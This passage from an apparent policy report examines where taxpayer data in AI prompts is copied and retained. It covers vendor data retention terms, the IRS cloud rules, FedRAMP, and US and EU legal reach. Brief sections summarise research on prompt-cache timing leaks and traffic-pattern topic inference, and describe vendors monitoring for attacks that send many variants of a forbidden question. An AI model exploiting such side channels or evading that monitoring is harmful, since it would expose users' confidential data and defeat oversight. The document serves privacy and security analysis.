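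The review also found two occasions when details were sent without hashing them. Since 2020 staff had sent names and countries to LinkedIn in plain text, because the officials who approved the lists assumed that the software hashed every field, when it hashed only the email addresses. Mersi could not say how many people this affected.

The other disclosure began with a technical fault. In early 2024, a list of more than 200,000 people produced fewer than 1,000 matches on Facebook. A support worker at Meta, Facebook's owner, asked for the original file, and Inland Revenue staff emailed it. The file held 268,068 unhashed entries with names, dates of birth, phone numbers and email addresses. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner, the national regulator, found it particularly concerning that Inland Revenue "apparently had no idea" about the incidents until it carried out the review. An AI vendor's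 support staff could likewise ask for an original file if a model kept misreading coded returns.

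## Where a prompt is copied and stored inside a hosted service

Even a carefully redacted prompt about the landscaper contains protected figures, and several machines copy it while the service produces an answer. Most of these copies last less than a minute, but others last a month, a year or until someone deletes them.

### From the examiner's laptop to the chip

The prompt usually goes first to a gateway, a server where the agency or its integrator checks the examiner's identity, applies any redaction and forwards the request. Gateways commonly log the whole prompt and the answer. If the integrator runs the gateway, its technicians may be able to read that log, and their debugging software may keep another copy. A promise by the model developer to delete prompts does not cover the gateway log or the debugging copy.

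The gateway then sends the prompt over an encrypted connection. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes a typical arrangement, in which the encryption protocol TLS protects data in transit and the standard cipher AES-256 protects stored data. According to OpenAI's developer documentation of November 2026, the company uses Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure firm, to decrypt requests sent to its US and European regional addresses, so Cloudflare's machines briefly handle readable text. A tax agency that used those addresses would probably need to authorise Cloudflare as a recipient too.

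The prompt must be decrypted by the time it reaches the accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model. Good encryption makes $412,000 and $471,000 look like unrelated random strings, which an ordinary model can't compare. Some encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but it is far too slow for the largest models. The return is therefore unencrypted in the server's memory while the model processes it.

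While the model writes the memo, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole file for each new word. In Llama 3 70B, whose weights Meta has published, these results take up about 0.33 megabytes per token. An audit file of 20,000 tokens, roughly 80 kilobytes of text, would fill about 6.5 gigabytes of memory.

Producing these results takes a lot of computation, so vendors often keep them for a while, which is called prompt caching. If the examiner asks a second question about the same return, the service can skip the part it has already processed. OpenAI may hold an encrypted cache for up to 24 hours on the machine that contains the chip. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, also as of November 2026, describes a cache that stays in memory and disappears promptly once it expires. Both companies allow caching under zero data retention. A cache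 consists of numbers, but anyone who obtained it along with the model's weights might be able to reconstruct much of the prompt.

### Leaks through timing and traffic

A cached prompt gets a faster answer, so if customers share a cache, one customer can test whether another has recently sent a particular text by timing responses. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, found caches shared between customers at seven providers. Several changed their systems after the researchers told them. Keeping each customer's cache separate prevents customers from detecting each other's prompts this way.

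Encrypted traffic also reveals its size and timing. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers to recognise conversations about money laundering from those patterns alone. Across the 28 models they tested, the classifiers often had close to perfect scores. Vendors can obscure the patterns by adding random padding to each message. For the landscaper, both leaks are less serious than a readable log. They might confirm a guess or reveal a topic, but a tax office's questions are predictably about tax, and neither study recovered a document like a bank summary.

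### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing is designed to stop the server's administrators from reading the memory where the model runs. The processor encrypts that memory with keys that stay inside the chip, and a compatible accelerator blocks outside access to its own memory. Before sending a prompt, the agency's gateway requests an attestation, a hardware-signed report that identifies the software inside the protected area. If the agency trusts that software version, the gateway encrypts the prompt so that only that software can decrypt it.

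The agency can then check a technical barrier instead of relying on the vendor's promise. But the software inside the protected area still handles readable text and might write every prompt to a log. An attestation shows only which program is running, so someone the agency trusts has to inspect the code, and the agency has to approve each new version.

The hardware can also fail. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems by placing a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most thieves lack but which data centre staff, whom confidential computing is partly meant to exclude, may have. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 conference talk, OpenAI engineer Tetali argued that such technology can give stronger guarantees than policy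 alone, and listed software updates and incident handling among the unsolved problems.

### Misuse screening and human review

Vendors also examine prompts and answers for signs that a customer is using the model to plan a cyberattack, commit fraud or do other harm. Software can screen each request as it arrives without storing anything, but longer-term monitoring and human review require a stored copy.

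Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud without giving OpenAI access to the prompts. According to Microsoft's documentation, current in May 2026, when its software detects signs of abuse, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. AI models review the sample first, followed by authorised Microsoft employees if necessary. Each employee needs a manager's approval and can open only flagged material or requests that form part of a suspicious pattern.

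The landscaper's audit is unlikely to look dangerous, but a tax examiner's question about how a shop might hide cash could resemble a request for help hiding it. A false alarm could then expose a tax return to a reviewer at the vendor, who would have to meet the same conditions as any other contractor employee who sees returns.

### What zero data retention covers

Under zero data retention, the vendor stores neither the prompt nor the answer after returning the answer. Customers generally have to ask for it. OpenAI approves applicants individually. Anthropic turns it on separately for each organisation account, so a new IRS account would not be covered just because an older one was.

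Cloud providers have their own storage settings. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers models from many developers through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data retention*, as of June 2026, a customer can choose a mode called "none", which prevents AWS from writing requests or answers to durable storage. Bedrock then blocks any model that requires retention. An agency can also forbid its staff to choose another mode. On Azure, approved customers can stop their prompts from being stored and reviewed by people for misuse, although automated screening may continue.

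| Service and date of terms | Default for an ordinary request | With retention turned off | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, November 2026 | Misuse logs for up to 30 days; one main interface also stores responses for at least 30 days | No prompts or answers in misuse logs | Cache for up to 24 hours; files and batch jobs until deleted; images flagged as possible child abuse |
| Anthropic API, November 2026 | No stored conversation, except 30 days for its most capable models | Nothing stored after the answer | Flagged content for up to two years; batch jobs for 29 days; files until deleted or expired |
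| Microsoft Azure, May 2026 | Sampled prompts stored for human review; no period stated | No storage for human review | Files and saved conversations until the customer deletes them |
| AWS Bedrock, June 2026 | Depends on the model; AWS may keep data for safety | Nothing in durable storage | Models that require retention become unavailable |

Anthropic's default retention period is less clear than it looks in the table, because a 30-day setting is described as "standard" on the same page. An agency on ordinary terms should have the period written into its contract.

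The exceptions matter most when a tool does more than answer one question. If the examiner's software uploads the bank summaries through a file-storage feature instead of placing them in the prompt, the vendor keeps them until somebody deletes them or they expire. If the IRS submits thousands of returns overnight as a batch job, the vendor must store them until it processes them. Anthropic also keeps the transcripts of agents it hosts until the customer deletes them. A connection to an outside tool may send part of the record to another company with its own retention policy.

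A customer can use features that zero retention doesn't cover without noticing, because Anthropic's API does not block those requests. It does block ineligible features for customers with its arrangement for medical records, and a tax agency could build the same kind of block into its own gateway. AWS warns that some models on Bedrock may keep data for safety review even when a developer sets a response's "store" option to false. The customer can't retrieve that data. Only the "none" mode guarantees that AWS stores nothing.

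Vendors also make exceptions for legal requirements and misuse. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers even under zero retention, though not necessarily the text that produced them. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), people review images that the company's software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, regardless of the retention setting, because US law requires the company to report such material.

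An agency can check some of these settings. Azure shows "ContentLogging" as false once Microsoft has turned off storage for misuse review, and Bedrock reports the mode that applies to each model. Checking would catch a forgotten application or a misconfigured project, but it can't prove that no copy exists elsewhere in the vendor's systems.

A copy of a file might survive in an older backup after the service removes the file from its live database, so a contract should specify whether a promised deletion date includes backups. A service can also delay deletion by design. For example, OpenAI removes objects stored by its older Assistants feature 30 days after the customer deletes them.

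### Why the strongest models are harder to use without retention

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six as of late November, including Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model. An agency with an ordinary zero-retention agreement could still use Anthropic's other models, but would need an exception for these.

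Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company stores conversations because some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one works, and a system that deletes each request immediately can't connect them. By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example if a conversation is flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

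A tax agency has reason to object if a vendor keeps returns to detect misuse of its product, because the contractor exception covers work for tax administration and the vendor is partly serving its own purposes. The vendor could answer that security monitoring is part of running the service safely and would also catch a thief using an examiner's stolen password. That is a fair point, but the agency knows who its examiners are and could check its own logs for signs of stolen passwords.

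Vendors have started to offer a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) describes a system that can store monitoring data in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys. Anthropic's software analyses the data and sends any warnings to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. The company planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026 and offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models in the meantime.

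OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an account of OpenAI's technical guide by the consultancy Convective, explains that the software encrypts selected prompts and answers and writes them to the customer's storage, where the customer must keep them for 30 days. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, but not the content. This is an improvement for a tax agency because OpenAI's staff hold no readable archive. However, automated systems outside the agency still process the return, and the agency has another store of tax data to protect.

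Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches to data retention in August, but their positions have since moved closer. Anthropic now allows some exceptions, and OpenAI's November terms allow it to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. Depending on the arrangement it then imposes, OpenAI may keep encrypted logs that its staff can review only if the law requires it, or may keep flagged content for human review. An agency could therefore lose the zero-retention setting that its privacy assessment relied on.

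It can also be hard to tell which company holds the retained copy. According to AWS's June documentation, Bedrock shares prompts sent to Claude Fable 5 with Anthropic, which may keep them for up to 30 days. According to Anthropic's later guidance, retained data from Bedrock stays in AWS. The terms may have changed in between, but the IRS would need a definite answer, because Anthropic would need written authorisation if it received the returns.

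### What a government edition changes

Government editions of cloud services mostly change who can access the data. As of July 2025, Microsoft's *IRS 1075 overview* describes the same security controls in Azure and Azure Government. The government edition adds contractual commitments to store customer data in the United States and to limit potential access to screened US persons. Buying it doesn't by itself turn off misuse logs or delete uploaded files, so the agency still has to check each model and feature.

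Both editions let the agency control the encryption keys for stored data, which IRS rules for tax data in the cloud strongly emphasize. Controlling the keys can stop the cloud provider from reading a saved tax file, but it doesn't protect the file during inference.

### The New York Times order

A court can override a provider's promise to delete data. In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI for using its articles to train ChatGPT. The Times and other publishers argued that deleted chats might contain evidence, for instance if someone had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall and then deleted the chat. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete.

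The order affected consumer ChatGPT accounts, the Team plan for smaller organisations and ordinary API customers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the education edition or API customers with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had no stored logs to preserve. OpenAI objected that this forced it to break its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, and Wang approved the change in October. The company still had to keep the logs it had already saved. In November, Wang separately ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million consumer chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

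A government office that used the ordinary API that summer would have expected OpenAI to delete its prompts within 30 days, but OpenAI had to keep them for months because of a lawsuit that did not involve the office. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current terms still allow longer retention when the law requires it. Zero retention gave better protection because it left nothing to preserve, although a future court could try to make a vendor start saving data.

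### Why the agency keeps its own log

The IRS's AI governance policy requires an audit trail of all access to taxpayer data, so the IRS can't ask everyone to keep nothing. Prompt logs must be kept for one year and incident logs for the life of the system. If the landscaper disputes the audit, the log can show whether the model invented a deposit or the examiner misread the memo. It can also show whether an employee used the tool to look up a neighbour.

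A complete log of prompts is itself a privacy risk. If 2,000 examiners each sent 20 prompts a day for 250 working days, the log would hold 10 million prompts after a year. Many would contain parts of returns and bank records. Because the log would put these in one searchable place, a thief might find it more useful than any single case file.

The usual solution is for the gateway to record each exchange in storage the agency controls, and for the contract to require zero retention everywhere else, including by the vendor. The agency also knows things the vendor may not, such as which examiner used the shared account and which case the question concerned. It can reduce the risk of keeping the log by storing user activity records separately from the text of the prompts and letting fewer people open the text. The log could point to the return in the case file instead of copying it, as long as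 investigators can still reconstruct exactly what the model received.

This arrangement is harder with a ready-made chat product, where the conversation history is normally stored first in the vendor's system. OpenAI lets organisations connect logs from their ChatGPT workspace to their own audit tools, but exporting a copy doesn't remove the original. Anthropic's compliance service stores transcripts from some desktop tools for six years unless the customer sets a shorter period. An agency that intended to keep prompts for only one year would have to change that setting before its examiners logged in.

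## Rules on where tax records may be stored and processed

Every copy of a prompt is on a machine in some country, as is every technician who could open it. Suppose the landscaper's state also taxes the business. The state tax agency receives a copy of the federal return from the IRS, and an examiner there wants to use the same kind of AI tool. The IRS publishes detailed rules on where the agency may send that copy.

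### Storage, inference and access

When vendors promise "data residency", they may mean where they store data, where they run the model, or where the people with access to the data work. A service might store the examiner's conversation in Virginia, run the model in Ireland because its American chips are busy, and let an engineer in India log in to the Virginia server to fix a fault. A vendor that had promised only to store data in the United States could do all of this without breaking its promise.

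Carahsoft, which resells software to governments, advertises "U.S.-only data residency" for OpenAI's federal service. A buyer can't tell from that phrase alone which of these places it covers. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, Enterprise plan customers can choose US-only inference. That fixes where the model runs, but the customer has to look elsewhere in the contract for terms on storage and staff access.

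The promise about screened US persons in Microsoft's government cloud also does not ensure compliance with the IRS rule, which depends on where a person is working. A US person is generally a citizen or permanent resident, wherever they are, so an American engineer who logged in from Lisbon could meet a nationality condition and still break the rule.

### What the IRS requires of the state agency

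Publication 1075 is the IRS's security rulebook for federal, state and local agencies that receive federal tax information (FTI), meaning returns and return information that the IRS has passed on. The IRS Office of Safeguards, which checks these agencies, also publishes guidance on applying the rulebook to cloud services.

Under this guidance, an agency must keep all FTI within US legal jurisdiction, including during processing and in backups. US territories, embassies and military bases count as onshore. Nobody may access the data from abroad, and all support for the agency's system must come from the United States. Inspectors record any offshore storage or access they discover as a critical finding. The agency or its provider must also give the IRS a complete list of the data centres that will receive, process, transmit or store the data. Many cloud companies don't routinely tell customers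 this, so the state agency may have to negotiate for the list before it can use the tool.

At least 45 days before sending any federal tax information (FTI) to the cloud, an agency must notify the IRS Office of Safeguards. The notice describes the agency's own security controls, the service's FedRAMP authorization, the physical locations and the use of encryption. The agency must also assess the risks of the move and repeat the assessment every year. The contract must require the cloud provider to tell the agency at least 45 days before it discloses FTI to a subcontractor, so an AI vendor could not share FTI with a new subcontractor right away.

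The provider must isolate the agency's data and software so that other customers on the same machines can't reach them. Inside its own account, the agency should keep federal tax information (FTI) apart from other information as far as possible. If it can't, it must label the FTI down to the individual data element before the data enters the cloud, and track it in audit logs.

Text written by a language model is hard to label by source. An examiner's prompt might combine a federal return, a state return and a local business licence. The software can label each document, but the model's memo mixes facts from all three, sometimes in one sentence. The safest course is to label the whole memo as federal tax information (FTI), which also puts the state facts under federal restrictions.

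The encryption rule is harder to meet because the agency must control the encryption keys in a public cloud so that the provider's staff cannot read the data, and key control alone can't prevent that during inference. The agency could use confidential computing, or it could treat the provider's staff as people with access to federal tax information (FTI), who must have background checks, annual training and a justified need for access.

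Human services agencies, which use tax data to check who qualifies for benefits, may not hire contractors for work that discloses this data to the contractors. According to an IRS form quoted by Microsoft, these agencies may still use a cloud service if only they hold the encryption keys, because the IRS considers this a "logical barrier". A hosted model that decrypts the data on the vendor's machine seems to remove that barrier.

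The IRS can accept substitute controls that protect the data equally well. Its fairly narrow definition of a cloud includes shared hardware, several customers and payment by usage, so a model on machines reserved for one state might fall outside the cloud rules. But the IRS would then inspect the system by its ordinary methods.

### Rules for the IRS and its contractors

Publication 1075 applies to agencies that receive tax data from the IRS. The IRS's own manual covers the federal examiner's tool. In its AI governance policy, the IRS requires AI projects to follow chapter 10.8 of that manual, on information technology security, as well as its privacy rules.

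IRS contractors follow a separate rulebook, Publication 4812, which requires them to keep FTI in clouds with FedRAMP authorization at the Moderate or High level. They need approval from the contracting officer and the agency's cybersecurity staff before using any cloud service for IRS work, and the contracting officer must also approve any use of AI. The IRS prohibits contractors from putting tax information into publicly available tools such as ChatGPT and treats doing so as "an intentional unauthorized disclosure and data breach". Part of its policy for employees uses the weaker "may be". The publication's sections on cloud services and AI don't include the 45-day notice or the list of data centres, so the team buying the examiner's tool should write the permitted locations into the contract.

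The IRS also analyses cloud providers itself after FedRAMP approves them, according to TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed in the Cloud Security Assessment, Approval, and Monitoring Processes* (2024). In June 2026, TIGTA (2026) found that IRS cloud contracts lacked specific elements of an exit strategy, the plan for moving data and work to another provider. Without such a plan, the IRS would find it harder to leave a vendor that moved processing abroad.

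### Why FedRAMP is necessary but not enough

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began in 2012 to spare federal agencies from each examining the same cloud service from scratch. An independent assessor tests the service against a standard set of security controls, and agencies reuse the results. The traditional levels are Low, Moderate and High, based on how much harm a breach could do. Each agency still decides whether to use the service for its own data.

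The state agency may put FTI only in a cloud service with FedRAMP authorization at the Moderate level or above. The IRS then relies on the FedRAMP assessment instead of regularly inspecting the provider itself. But the IRS states that authorization alone does not satisfy Publication 1075. The agency must still provide its own encryption keys and 45-day notice, add contract rules on background checks and training for staff who can see FTI, and test the controls it manages itself. The provider's authorization would not correct an agency error such as giving every employee access to the audit tool.

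The IRS also requires separate authorization for a software service built on an authorized cloud, so an AI service can't rely on the cloud's authorization. The cloud's assessor examined its data centres and servers, but not the AI company's login system, its prompt logs or the engineers who can open those logs.

Anthropic points out that FedRAMP authorizes cloud services, and that a model is only a software component. So an agency has to check whether the particular service it will use to reach Claude is authorized. For example, Claude in Amazon's Bedrock service has FedRAMP High authorization when it runs in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's government cloud, but Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic's own interface with billing through Amazon, has no FedRAMP authorization.

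An exception covers software that an integrator installs for one agency. The integrator's audit tool needs no FedRAMP authorization of its own if it runs in a dedicated account on a cloud that meets the IRS's requirements, with separate encryption keys and access controls. The exception would not apply if the integrator ran one shared service for twenty states.

### The faster route for AI services

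Traditional FedRAMP authorization relied heavily on long written descriptions of a service's security. In March 2025 the government announced FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated checks and measurable results. That August, FedRAMP (2025) gave priority to AI chat services for everyday use by federal workers. To qualify, a service needed demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. It also had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API.

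FedRAMP's rules changed again that summer. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) explains that the new rulebook, which becomes mandatory on 1 January 2027, calls authorizations "certifications". FedRAMP (2026) describes Class A as an entry level, Class B as an update of Low and Class C as the replacement for Moderate. It opened applications for all three in August. It planned to pilot Class D, the counterpart of High, in late 2026 and offer it formally in early 2027.

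Perplexity, an AI search company, received the first full Class C certification under the new rules, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). By early November, nearly 100 products had begun the process. ChatGPT still held a pilot certification. The table shows the main routes to frontier models in autumn 2026, based on Will, Anthropic and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*.

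| Service | FedRAMP status | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI API, government versions | Moderate (Class C, 20x pilot) | OpenAI's separate government service |
| Claude for Government | High | Inside the authorized environment of Palantir, a data analytics company |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | High in GovCloud; Moderate in the commercial US East and West regions | AWS |
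| Claude on Google's Vertex AI, with its Assured Workloads controls | High | Google Cloud |
| Claude Enterprise and Anthropic's own API | None; Anthropic is seeking Moderate for Claude Enterprise | Anthropic's commercial service |
| Gemini for Government | Low (Class B, 20x pilot) | Google |

With only a Class B certification, Gemini for Government would not meet the level the IRS requires for FTI. ChatGPT probably qualifies, because FedRAMP lists it as equivalent to Moderate, with one agency authorization. But the IRS guidance doesn't mention 20x, and it calls for authorization by a federal agency or by a joint board that the government has since replaced. A state agency should therefore get the Office of Safeguards to confirm that ChatGPT qualifies before sending it tax returns. If the agency chose Claude for Government, it would also have to find out whether Palantir's staff could see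 the returns.

### Four ways to send the same return

The state examiner could reach a model through a personal account with a consumer chatbot, a business contract for a commercial interface that may run the model in any country, a commercial cloud that the agency restricts to US regions, or a government cloud.

| IRS rule | Consumer chatbot | Commercial interface, global routing | Commercial cloud, US regions only | Government cloud |
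|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Moderate or above | Breaks | Breaks, unless that exact service is authorized | Meets, if the authorization covers the service and region | Meets, if the authorization covers the service |
| Storage in the US | Breaks: no enforceable limit | Depends on the contract | Meets, if backups and logs also stay there | Meets, if the contract covers every copy |
| Inference in the US | Breaks: no enforceable limit | Breaks | Meets, if all rerouting stays in the US | Meets, if all rerouting stays in the US |
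| Access and support from the US | Breaks: no enforceable limit | Unproven | Unproven without a contract term | Usually meets; the contract should limit location as well as nationality |
| Isolation and agency-held keys | Breaks | Rarely meets in full | Possible for stored data; inference needs more | Possible for stored data; inference needs more |
| Notice, data centre list and labels | Breaks | Breaks without a complete list | The agency must do this | The agency must do this |

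Agencies don't always need a government cloud. Microsoft tells them that they can meet the requirements of Publication 1075 in either its commercial or its government cloud, and that they should not base their choice on the publication. In either cloud, an agency still fails to comply if it forgets the notice or leaves global routing on.

### When the service reroutes a prompt

Specialised chips are expensive, and demand for them peaks during working hours. Cloud companies therefore offer to send a request to another region when the nearest one is full. Amazon calls this cross-region inference on Bedrock. The customer sends the prompt to one region, and the service chooses where to process it from a fixed set of regions, which may cover the United States or most of the world. Microsoft sells similar options on Azure. Stored data stays in the chosen region, but the service may process the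 prompt elsewhere, so a provider can truthfully say it stores a customer's data in Virginia even if it processed the prompt in Dublin.

Rerouting the landscaper's return from Virginia to Oregon is acceptable if both data centres are on the agency's list. Rerouting it to Dublin breaks the rule, even if the server there deletes the prompt within a second, because the rule covers processing as well as storage. The agency therefore needs a list of every possible destination, including those used only in an emergency. It should also check the integrator's gateway, which may switch to a different vendor's model if the first one fails.

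An agency can prevent such accidents by making misdirected requests fail. OpenAI gives its government API a separate web address, and a request from a government account to the ordinary commercial address returns an error. The examiner may have to wait ten minutes for the memo, but that delay matters little in an audit.

Restricted regions can also receive models late. When Anthropic announced in June 2025 that Claude had approval for sensitive work in GovCloud, the available models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. Both were about a year old, and commercial customers already had Claude 4. AWS still approves each Claude model separately for GovCloud. Delays elsewhere have shortened. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 models reached OpenAI's government service in August 2026. That service now offers all the flagship GPT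 models from OpenAI's commercial API.

Government versions of AI services still lack some features of the commercial versions. OpenAI's government service has no image, speech or transcription models in its API, and its web search uses stored copies of pages instead of the live web. Claude for Government has no browser or mobile version. If the agency offers no approved way to transcribe an interview with the landscaper, an examiner might be tempted to upload the recording to a consumer app. A strict rule for the official tool could therefore lead staff to put some records into a much less secure one.

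### Australia and Canada

Canada leaves more to each department's judgment. Under its Directive on Service and Digital, which took effect in April 2020, departments must consider computing facilities in Canada, or in Canadian government premises abroad, as a principal option for data marked Protected B or higher. That typically includes individual tax records. A 2017 direction had required departments to store such data in those facilities. The directive's wording means a department could justify using a foreign facility, a choice the American state agency doesn't have. Because the clause is about facilities, it doesn't settle whether a technician abroad may log in to a server in Toronto.

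Australia's rules focus more on who owns the facility. Its Hosting Certification Framework, introduced in 2021, directs agencies to use certified providers for data marked PROTECTED and for systems that serve the whole government. The higher grade of certification is for providers that let the government set conditions on their ownership and control. The lower grade uses financial penalties or incentives to guard against a change of owner. Ownership matters partly because a foreign parent company may be subject to foreign courts. Agencies choose markings according to the damage a leak could do, so one landscaper's file might carry a lower marking than a database of millions of taxpayers.

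Australia's rules also address rerouting more directly than Canada's directive. Under the Information Security Manual, the government's main cybersecurity guide, agencies are to state in contracts where a provider will process, store and communicate data, and how much notice it must give of changes. A vendor that wanted to add Singapore to its overflow regions would have to notify the agency first.

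### Whether location rules add security

Critics of location rules argue that security depends on a provider's controls, not on where it keeps the data. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, has long made this argument. A thief can attack a server from anywhere in the world, and good encryption works equally well wherever the server is. A wider choice of regions also makes it easier to keep a service running after a fire or power cut.

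The rules also cost money. When Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged 10 percent more for US-only inference, so an agency with a $2 million bill would pay another $200,000. Delays in getting new models also add work if the newer models make fewer mistakes, because an examiner using a year-old model has more errors to catch.

The critics are most persuasive about encrypted storage. If the state agency holds the only keys, staff in Dublin cannot read a copy stored there. The IRS accepts this reasoning when it allows encryption as a way to keep contractors from reading data, but its location rule has no similar exception for encrypted copies abroad.

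The argument against location rules is weaker for inference. If a server technician copied the landscaper's return, American prosecutors could reach that person much more easily in Ohio than overseas. IRS inspectors can also visit a building in Ohio without another government's permission. Location rules would not stop a careless employee from emailing a file, as happened in New Zealand, or a hacker with a stolen password. But they do make the criminal penalties for disclosure more credible, which helps whenever the vendor's staff could read a return.

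## Foreign laws and suppliers that reach data kept at home

The IRS wants its data kept in the United States partly because American prosecutors have jurisdiction over the people who handle it there. That jurisdiction also covers American companies whose servers are abroad. Suppose a French tax examiner used an American vendor's model in a Paris data centre to review a Lyon landscaper's file. The file would never leave France, but a US court could still order the vendor to hand over any copy it had kept.

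Data residency concerns where the file is stored. Data sovereignty means that one state's law and institutions control the file, which depends not only on its location but also on which company runs the machines and which governments can give that company orders. A foreign supplier creates three separate risks for the French agency: the supplier's home government may compel it to disclose data, the service may suddenly stop, and the agency may become too dependent on the supplier to leave when prices or terms change.

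### How a US order reaches a server abroad

In 2013 US investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. An appeals court ruled in 2016 that the warrant did not cover them, and Congress responded in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act. Its central rule, now section 2713 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Publication of White Paper on the CLOUD Act*, the Act only restored the practice from before the 2016 ruling and gave investigators no new authority to acquire data. That may be right, but a provider covered by the rule can still be required to disclose a file it stores in Paris.

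One of several conditions for an order is that the United States must have jurisdiction over the company, as the legal scholars Swire and Daskal explain in a guide for foreign governments. A European company with enough business in America could also fall under US jurisdiction, although Swire and Daskal note that US courts can't issue a warrant to a company outside US territory.

The company must also provide a communication service or a "remote computing service", which means storing or processing data for the public. Hosting a model probably counts as processing. The company must control the data as well. A cloud provider that holds a month of logs has prompts to hand over, but a developer that supplied a sealed copy of its model does not.

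The next condition is the legal standard in section 2703, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. To get the contents of a file, investigators normally need a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause that someone committed a specific crime and that the data contains evidence of it. The statute also allows a subpoena or a less demanding court order for some stored content if the government notifies the customer, but the Justice Department has generally used warrants for content since an appeals court ruling in 2010. The law firm CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty* notes that a warrant must specify particular things to search for. Investigators could therefore use one to get the Lyon landscaper's file, but not to collect France's tax records in bulk.

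When the government has a warrant, it doesn't have to tell the customer, and a court can forbid the vendor from telling them. The French agency might therefore never learn of the warrant and would have to rely on the vendor to contest it.

The vendor can argue that the order is unlawful, too burdensome or in conflict with another country's law. The CLOUD Act added a procedure for such conflicts, but only for countries that have signed an executive agreement with the United States and give providers similar rights. The vendor has 14 days to file a motion, and must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident and that disclosure would risk breaking the other country's law. The court then weighs the needs of the investigation against the foreign government's interests, the penalties the vendor would face and whether investigators could get the data another way.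 Meanwhile, the vendor must preserve the data but usually doesn't have to hand it over.

The United Kingdom and Australia have signed such agreements. Swire and Daskal doubt that the EU as a whole could sign one under the act, and suggest an EU framework for agreements with individual member states. Without an agreement, a vendor in the French case could still raise the conflict of laws, but only under older, vaguer principles of respect between courts.

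Zero data retention protects the file better than any of these motions, as it did for OpenAI's customers in the New York Times case. Investigators can ask a provider to preserve records for 90 days and can renew the request for another 90, but that rule covers records "in its possession" and does not clearly require the provider to start saving prompts it normally deletes.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress must renew periodically, has given US intelligence agencies a separate way to obtain data. It allows them to target foreigners abroad without an individual warrant and to require technical help from providers. A foreign government therefore can't judge its exposure to US data collection from the CLOUD Act alone.

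### What European law says about such an order

Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes a foreign court's order for personal data enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance between prosecutors. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) that a foreign request is not in itself a legal reason to disclose data. A company in the EU that wants to comply needs both a lawful basis for using the data and a lawful ground for sending it abroad. If a legal assistance treaty exists, the company should generally refer the foreign authority to the national body that handles such requests.

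The guidelines also describe a gap in Article 48 that matters for American cloud companies. If a US court orders a parent company in Seattle to produce the file, and the parent asks its French subsidiary for it, Article 48 doesn't apply, because the order went to a company in the United States. The subsidiary must still obey the GDPR's other rules on transfers.

The vendor could then face conflicting legal duties. Under the GDPR, a company processing data for the French agency must tell the agency about a foreign demand unless EU or national law forbids it, and an American gag order doesn't qualify for that exception. Telling the agency would therefore defy a US court, while handing over the file without a lawful ground risks a European fine of up to 4 percent of the vendor's worldwide turnover. This gives the vendor a strong reason to fight the order, but it doesn't physically prevent disclosure.

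### The EU-US transfer arrangement

Since July 2023, European organisations have been able to send personal data to US companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework without arranging further safeguards. The European Commission decided that the framework protects the data adequately. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

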